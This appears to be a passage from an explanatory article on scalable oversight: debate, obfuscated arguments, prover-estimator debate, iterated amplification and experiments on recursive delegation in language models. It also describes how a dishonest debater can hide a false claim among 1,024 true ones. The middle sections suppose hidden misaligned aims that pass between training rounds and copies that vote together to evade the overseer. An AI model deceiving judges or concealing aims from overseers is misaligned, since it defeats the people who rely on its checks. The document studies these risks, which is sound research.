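Barnes and Christiano also give a general recipe for defending a false statement F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both A and "if A, then F". If A is true, the second claim is false, and if A is false, the first one is. So exactly one claim is false, and it is equally likely to be either. The debater then defends each claim in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, one of them false. A judge who checks ten at random has about a 1 per cent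 chance of finding it.

Voting doesn't help here. Nearly all the claims are true, so the copies may agree on every claim they check and be right each time. The error comes from trusting the conclusion after checking only a small part of the argument.

Such arguments are harder to reject because honest ones look similar. The honest arguments in the physics debates were also long, and a single mistake could undermine them. Two examples had about 30 claims each even when only partly expanded. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident about a claim, which is a lot to expect from a person.

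Amplification has the same weakness. According to a reply in the discussion of the post, the equivalent is a decomposition containing questions the model can't answer. The overseer can't always tell a good decomposition from an obfuscated one without going through the entire tree, work that distillation was supposed to avoid.

In theory, this greatly limits what debate can do. The proof that debate reaches PSPACE assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw. With debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only answers in MA, a class much like NP except that the checker may use random numbers. In practice, people could rely only on arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few mistakes. It is unclear how often this matters outside physics, and nobody had systematically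 tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep debaters from benefiting from obfuscation. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then has to pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

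The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If a program has a bug that neither side can locate, the estimator can give low probabilities to the claims that the program's parts work. Because the prover doesn't know where the bug is, it can't reliably point to a wrong probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's.

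The method also makes it harder for honest provers to win, because an honest estimator may be just as unsure about a correct argument. The proof that an honest prover wins requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Suppose an argument depends on 1,000 independent steps all being correct. If the estimator gives each step a probability of 99.9 per cent instead of 100, the chance that the argument holds falls to 37 per cent. The method rejects such arguments even when every step is correct, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. An honest prover therefore needs to find a stable argument, which may not be feasible for some true claims.

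The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem, caused by the way an earlier version defined stability. One researcher who admired the proof thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions. Another thought it should, at least for readers who had feared that false arguments would win, because the remaining difficulty is that true arguments may lose. The result is only suggestive for amplification. An overseer could ask helpers for probabilities instead of plain answers, but the proof depends on an opponent who gains by finding a wrong probability.

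### Do aligned parts make an aligned whole?

The critic who asked how one-day copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation also doubted that the whole system would be safe, even if every copy were competent and meant well and nobody attacked it.

The critic compared the system to the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows only English sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle argued that the person can produce good answers without understanding Chinese. The critic argued instead that if the room orders a meal in Chinese, the person can't make it order what they like, because they don't know what the symbols mean. Similarly, kind people who each operate one part of a large computation can't use their kindness to guide a result that none of them understands. Letting them depart from the rules wouldn't help,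 because they wouldn't know when to do so.

Christiano replied that he wasn't assuming that aligned parts always make an aligned whole. He thought a system becomes misaligned because something in it optimises for the wrong result. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that well-meaning copies could still carry out a harmful optimisation together, which would put developers "back to square one".

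Christiano had given an example of how this might happen. One copy asks what the user wants and receives a description of the user's values. Another asks which behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions sound harmless, but the system is now searching for whatever scores highest on a description that may be incomplete. Christiano wrote that good sense isn't enough to prevent this, because the overseer must also understand which kinds of optimisation are dangerous. He hoped for theoretical progress on that question. He also worried that ideas which spread easily from copy to copy might dominate the group, whether or not they served its purpose.

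In a later discussion, another reader objected that there is always pressure towards misalignment, since even ordinary people who work for others pursue their own interests. Christiano answered that his goal was to remove that pressure, and that he hadn't claimed to have done so. The Chinese room comparison supports the conclusion that good members don't guarantee a good system. It doesn't show that the system will be bad, but Christiano still has to explain what else makes it safe.

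Distillation makes this harder, because the copies in later rounds are only imitations of people. The critic accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, but asked how quickly this assurance disappears as the imitation becomes less exact. An imitation that is just slightly less clever may be fine, but one that people merely can't tell apart from the original could differ in any way they fail to notice. The critic compared this to a program that solves Rubik's Cubes correctly while secretly using the computer's memory to transmit radio signals, which testing its solutions would never reveal.

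A hidden aim of this kind can pass from round to round. Suppose the agent from round 6 has one. In round 7, the overseer's helpers are copies of that agent, and the next agent learns from answers they helped to produce. The copies all share the aim, so they can vote together, and the overseer relies mainly on them for help in looking for it. If each round had a 2 per cent chance of introducing an undetected aim, and nothing later removed it, the chance of having one after ten rounds would be about 18 per cent.

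Christiano agreed that exact imitation was unrealistic and that he needed other defences. He wanted the overseer and copies of the previous agent to inspect how the agent in training reaches its answers, as well as the answers themselves. Together, the overseer and the copies should be more capable than the agent they inspect. He also wanted methods for finding the situations in which that agent would behave worst. He said that proof that either defence was impossible would largely convince him his approach was doomed. Neither defence is reliable if distillation makes the agent stronger than its teacher, as Hubinger warned it might.

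Meyerson and colleagues argue that the very small steps that made the million-move solution possible could also make AI systems safer, because people can restrict and inspect what each copy does, and copies that see so little would find it hard to conspire. But small steps also carry a risk, because a copy that sees only one move can't tell what the moves are for. This did no harm in Towers of Hanoi, because the researchers knew the whole plan and could check the final position of the disks.

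## Does deeper delegation help today's language models?

One level of delegation often helps current language models, but a second or third level helps some of them and makes others worse. In the systems below, the copies delegate while answering a single question. Some developers first trained the model to delegate, but none repeated the loop of training a model on the group's answers and then using it as the group's new helper.

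### Subquestions in fresh contexts

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues compared several ways for a model to reason before it answers. They used an assistant with the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3. One of their example questions is whether the cartoon dog Scooby-Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch.

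With chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in one context and then answers. With "factored decomposition", the model writes subquestions, such as how big a Great Dane is and how big a kangaroo's pouch is, and separate runs answer them. Each run receives one subquestion with some instructions and worked examples, but not the original question. The model can use the answers to rewrite its remaining subquestions before it gives a final answer. This is one level of delegation, like the one-step recipe in Ought's Primer, except that later subquestions can depend on earlier answers.

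The researchers also tested an intermediate method, in which the model writes the subquestions and their answers in a single context. Comparing it with factored decomposition shows what answering the subquestions in fresh contexts contributes.

| Measure | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
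| Answers that changed after a mistake in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The accuracy figures come from 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The model scored 79.7 per cent when it saw worked examples but answered immediately, so factored decomposition, which uses fresh contexts, gave only about a third of the gain from chain of thought. On elementary science questions it scored 85.7 per cent, below the 88.0 per cent for answering immediately. The methods didn't use equal compute, but factored decomposition needs several runs for the reasoning that chain of thought does in one, so its score wasn't lower for lack of runs. Sometimes the model wrote a subquestion that nobody could answer without seeing the original question, got no useful reply, and repeated it unchanged.

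The other two measures concern faithfulness, which means how well the stated reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. In one test, the researchers inserted a mistake into a step and had the model continue from there. If the final answer stays the same, the model was probably ignoring its stated reasoning. Most of the improvement on this test came from writing subquestions at all, and fresh contexts added only five points. But greater sensitivity to inserted mistakes also makes real mistakes in subanswers more likely to reach the final answer.

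Fresh contexts mattered much more when the user suggested a wrong answer. The copies that answered subquestions never saw the suggestion, so it couldn't influence them unless a subquestion repeated it. The top run still saw it, which may be why accuracy fell at all. The model never mentioned the suggestion in its stated reasoning, so someone reading that reasoning couldn't have told that the suggestion had any effect.

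These tests cover only one model, now several generations old, and can't show directly how it reached its answers. They still give a reason to delegate that doesn't depend on extra computing power, because a copy can't be influenced by something it isn't given.

### Searching with one choice per copy

A model can delegate through many more levels if developers train it to. Yang and colleagues, who proved the theorems about delegation with limited context, also trained two models to delegate. In the first experiment, they fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on satisfiability puzzles, where the task is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition.

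Each copy sees the original puzzle, the values chosen so far and the conditions that remain. If the answer is already clear, the copy replies yes or no. Otherwise it sets one more variable and hands the smaller puzzle to a new copy. If that copy replies no, the caller tries the opposite value. The depth can therefore reach the number of variables, which was at most 15 in the training puzzles.

The model answered 98 per cent of easy puzzles correctly, 95 per cent of medium ones and 64 per cent of hard ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The hard puzzles had 31 to 50 conditions, more than any puzzle in training. Of the four larger models compared, Qwen3-235B did best on the easy and medium puzzles, with 88.0 and 64.8 per cent. None of the four scored above 53 per cent on the hard ones.

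This comparison is weak evidence about the effect of delegation itself. The researchers trained their model on the steps of a conventional solver, which supplied a correct decision at every point, whereas the larger models only received a prompt. A fair comparison would use the same small model trained on the same searches written out in one context, but the puzzle experiment doesn't include this. The test also used only 100 puzzles at each level of difficulty, so the model's true accuracy on hard ones could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 73 per cent.

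The second experiment does include such rivals. Yang and colleagues trained small networks from scratch to decide whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board. An exact solver supplied the searches, and three networks of the same design learned them in different formats, with the same number of training updates:

- In the chain-of-thought format, the whole search stays in one context.
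- In a format called PENCIL, the search also stays in one context, but the network can erase working and keep a summary.
- In the recursive format, a copy examines one board position and asks further copies about the positions that could follow. Each reply is only "win" or "lose".

| Format | Searches reproduced, familiar lengths | Searches reproduced, longer than in training | Right answer with a valid search | Longest context, in tokens |
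|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 73.4% | 1.0% | 81.6% | 16,356 |
| PENCIL | 71.0% | 5.6% | 90.6% | 595 |
| Recursive | 91.8% | 38.5% | 96.9% | 54 |

All three networks gave the correct final answer more than 96 per cent of the time on familiar lengths. But there are only two possible answers, so a network can often be right after a faulty search. The table's fourth column therefore counts an answer only if every move was legal and every conclusion followed from the replies.

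This is better evidence for delegation because the networks learned from the same searches. Total compute wasn't exactly equal, but the recursive network read shorter contexts, which takes less compute, so it probably didn't have a compute advantage. It still failed on most of the longer searches, where a single wrong step counts as a failure.

### Why seeing less can help

In theory, deep delegation lets a model with limited context solve problems that it couldn't solve by summarising. That doesn't explain the Go results very well, because all three networks could usually find the right answer on such a small board. A follow-up paper, *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests another explanation, arguing that a network may learn a better rule if it can't see anything outside the current subproblem.

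Two six-layer networks were trained on the same calculations to work out expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each stage. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. The chain-of-thought network read the full record of the calculation so far, including finished subproblems, while the recursive network read only the current subproblem.

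When the test expressions were of the same kind as the training expressions, the difference was small. The recursive network needed fewer examples, but the chain-of-thought network caught up once it had enough. Reading everything does little harm here because, as the researchers show, a network can learn to ignore what lies outside the subproblem with only a constant factor more parameters.

A standard result in learning theory then limits the cost. Suppose a learner picks the shortest rule that fits n examples, and the right rule takes k bits to describe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error rate on new examples of the same kind is at most

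(k × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

With k = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.70 per cent. If the learner can choose among a million times as many rules, the description grows by about 20 bits and the limit rises only to 0.71 per cent.

The bound says nothing about examples of a different kind. When the calculations became longer than any in training, the two networks separated quickly.

| Length of the calculation, compared with the training limit | Chain of thought | Recursive |
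|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The chain-of-thought network was soon no more accurate than guessing a digit at random, which is right 10 per cent of the time. It also got worse, though more gradually, as calls went deeper than in training, while the recursive network stayed accurate.

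To find out what the chain-of-thought network had learned, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training data. In one case, the final answer always equalled a value returned by a call deep inside the calculation, so a network that saw the full record could copy it. On test expressions where the two values differed, the chain-of-thought network gave the copied value 92.7 per cent of the time and the right answer 7.0 per cent. The recursive network, which couldn't see the value, was right 87.3 per cent of the time. Across six such shortcuts, accuracy was between 0.3 and 14.7 per cent for the network that saw the full record, and between 86.0 and 99.7 per cent for the one that saw only the subproblem.

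Yang and colleagues also prove that certain shortcuts must cause such failures. Suppose a network that reads the full record has found a rule shorter than any rule that fits the same data from the subproblems alone. If the network gave the same answers when shown only the subproblems, its rule would also fit the data from the subproblems alone, which contradicts the assumption that every such rule is longer. So the network answers at least one training subproblem correctly inside the record but wrongly when shown it alone.

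The argument assumes that the text of a subproblem contains everything a copy needs to solve it. This is always true of square(4), but it wasn't true of the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which somebody asks for a character's hand, or of some subquestions in the 2023 study. The guarantee also doesn't extend to new kinds of subproblem. The recursive network's accuracy fell on the longest calculations because some of the subproblems were longer than those in training. And the researchers chose how to divide every calculation, so the networks never had to find a good way to divide a new problem.

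### Letting a program ask the questions

Large general-purpose models can delegate without special training if they have suitable software. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores the user's prompt in a Python session instead of giving it to the model. The top model sees only a few facts about the prompt, such as its length and first words. It then writes code to inspect the text, split it and send pieces to other model runs. It can look at part of the results and write more code before answering.

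In the simplest form of amplification, the leader has to write every question and read every reply. A leader that can write a program to question its copies doesn't have this constraint. Comparing every pair in a list of 1,000 entries takes 499,500 questions. No leader could write that many within a limited context, but a short program with two loops can send them all and store the replies. The leader still has to decide what the program should do and read enough of the results to notice if something went wrong.

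Zhang and colleagues varied the maximum depth from 0 to 3. At depth 0, the model can write code but can't call other runs. At depth 1, its code can call a plain model. From depth 2, the called models also have their own Python sessions and can make further calls. When GPT-5 was the top model, most of the work below it went to the smaller GPT-5-mini to save money, so the helpers were weaker than GPT-5 and weren't true copies of it.

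Their four main tests were:

- CodeQA, questions about large collections of program files.
- BrowseComp-Plus, questions whose answers are spread over several of 1,000 documents.
- OOLONG, in which the system has to label nearly every entry in a long list and combine the labels.
- OOLONG-Pairs, which requires it to consider nearly every pair of entries.

The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model and test | Model alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
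|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
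| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

Much of the improvement needed no delegation. The documents in BrowseComp-Plus contain 6 to 11 million tokens, far more than either model can take in. Letting GPT-5 search them with code, using pointers to the stored data, raised its score from 0 to 88 without any helpers.

GPT-5's four scores average 56.5 at depth 0, 66.8 at depth 1, 70.0 at depth 2 and 71.0 at depth 3. The first level added about ten points, the second about three and the third about one. For Qwen3-Coder the averages are 43.2, 43.0, 41.8 and 41.5, so delegation didn't help overall, although a second level helped a lot on BrowseComp-Plus.

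The researchers didn't fix total compute, but they reported what each question cost. GPT-5's average cost per question over the four tests stayed between 39 and 53 cents at every depth and was lowest at depth 3, so its gains don't seem to come from spending more. Qwen3-Coder's average rose from 77 cents at depth 0 to $1.39 at depth 2, for slightly worse results. The depth in these tests is only a maximum. A model allowed three levels can answer after one, so the table doesn't show how deep the runs went.

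Extra levels of delegation helped GPT-5 most on OOLONG-Pairs, where the work grows with the square of the list's length. That test has only 20 questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain. OOLONG has 50 questions, so the two-percentage-point difference between depths 1 and 3 is a difference of one question.

Zhang and colleagues attribute Qwen3-Coder's decline to coding errors. The model made many more syntax errors than GPT-5, and from depth 2 its helpers also had to write code, so they made such errors too. Letting helpers delegate is therefore worthwhile only once the model itself can delegate reliably.

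One level of delegation also outperformed summarising. With GPT-5, it scored 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, compared with 0.1 for an agent that repeatedly summarised its context. A summariser has to decide what to discard, and on this test almost any discarded entry could belong to a pair that matters. According to Yang and colleagues' theorem, a model that summarises well enough can still solve anything that one level of delegation can.

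### Knowing how to split

Zhang and colleagues also tried LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of parts that depend on one another. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7 per cent. This rose to 50.6 per cent with Python and one level of delegation, and to 65.6 per cent when the prompt also explained how to divide the problems.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | One level | One level with hints on splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
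| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model with helpers did much worse than it did alone, but instructions on how to divide the work made the same model with the same helpers do somewhat better than the model alone. The large gains in logic and chess may come more from Python than from the helpers. Code suits both subjects, and the researchers don't report a run with code and no helpers for this test.

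Training can teach some of the same skill. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on 1,000 examples of Qwen3-Coder delegating on unrelated tasks. The median improvement on the four main tests was 28 per cent, and the trained model finished more than three times as fast because it made better decisions and fewer mistakes. The model learned to use helpers, which is nearly the opposite of distillation in iterated amplification, where a model learns to do without them.

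### One level against two

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) repeated two of these tests with other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. In the easier test, S-NIAH, the model has to find one item hidden in a long, irrelevant text. The other test, OOLONG, used texts of up to about 65,000 tokens.

| Model and test | Model alone | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 85.0 | 70.0 |
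| Kimi K2, S-NIAH | 100.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Wang concluded that a second level makes models "overthink", and some runs fit that description. In one S-NIAH test with two levels, the question asked for the "special magic numbers" mentioned in the text. DeepSeek replied with 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126, which are the magic numbers of nuclear physics and had nothing to do with the text. A copy working from a short subquestion had apparently answered from general knowledge. In another run, DeepSeek spent more than twelve minutes on a simple count, writing out every step and launching new calls to check answers it already had.

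The scores are weaker evidence. Wang ran 20 questions once in each condition, so DeepSeek's drop from 42.1 to 33.7 amounts to less than two questions. Its score of zero without delegation is misleading, because it had found the answers but wrote long explanations instead of using the required format. Its rise to 42.1 may therefore mostly reflect better formatting. Kimi K2 also lost points over format when it delegated, because it often returned a line of Python instead of the line's output.

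The delays are harder to dismiss. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek took an average of 3.6 seconds without delegation, 89.3 seconds with one level and 344.5 with two. The second level added time even though it reduced token use from about 25,200 to 20,100 per question. Wang suggests that some runs crashed early and others got stuck in slow chains of calls. The task is to find one phrase in a text the model can already read, so delegation has no benefit to offset the delay.

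*When to Use Subagents* (2026) reports a similar result with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The paper tests SAIGE, a system that shares a task among several agents, on two benchmarks, Deep Research Bench II and AgentIF-OneDay. The tests varied the maximum number of levels from one to three and the maximum number of agents from two to six. On both benchmarks, systems with more levels or more agents tended to score lower and use more tokens. Since the deeper systems did worse even with more compute, equal compute would hardly have changed this conclusion.

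These tests all used models that had learned to answer questions rather than to manage a hierarchy. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) describes a way to train agents to delegate, with much better results. On the TextCraft-Synth task, with contexts of 8,000 tokens, the trained recursive agents succeeded 95 per cent of the time overall and 88 per cent on hard problems. A single agent with the same context succeeded 24 per cent of the time overall and never on hard problems. The recursive agents did just as well with 8,000 tokens as without that limit.

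The limit here applied to each context, not to the total, so the recursive agents could use much more text than the single agent. The comparison was also only between delegating and not delegating, so it doesn't separate the effect of the first level of delegation from the effect of later levels.

### Limits on depth

Isolated contexts are already common in practice. Yang and colleagues mention engineering guides from Anthropic and OpenAI as examples. The number of delegation levels is a separate choice, and research systems differ. Zhang and colleagues use one level unless they state otherwise, and so does SAIGE.

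*Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) sets the default limit at three. Every subagent has the same tools as its parent and can start subagents of its own. Each receives its entry, relevant extracts from documents, and instructions about the form of the answer. The parent starts the subagents directly if there are up to five entries. If there are more, it writes a script to start them, because a script is worth the effort only when many subagents can work in parallel.

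The designers set a limit to stop the tree from growing without bound. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the cost of calls can become excessive. Even at depth 1, their typical run was cheaper than giving GPT-5 the whole prompt, but the average run was more expensive because a few runs went on for a long time without finding an answer.
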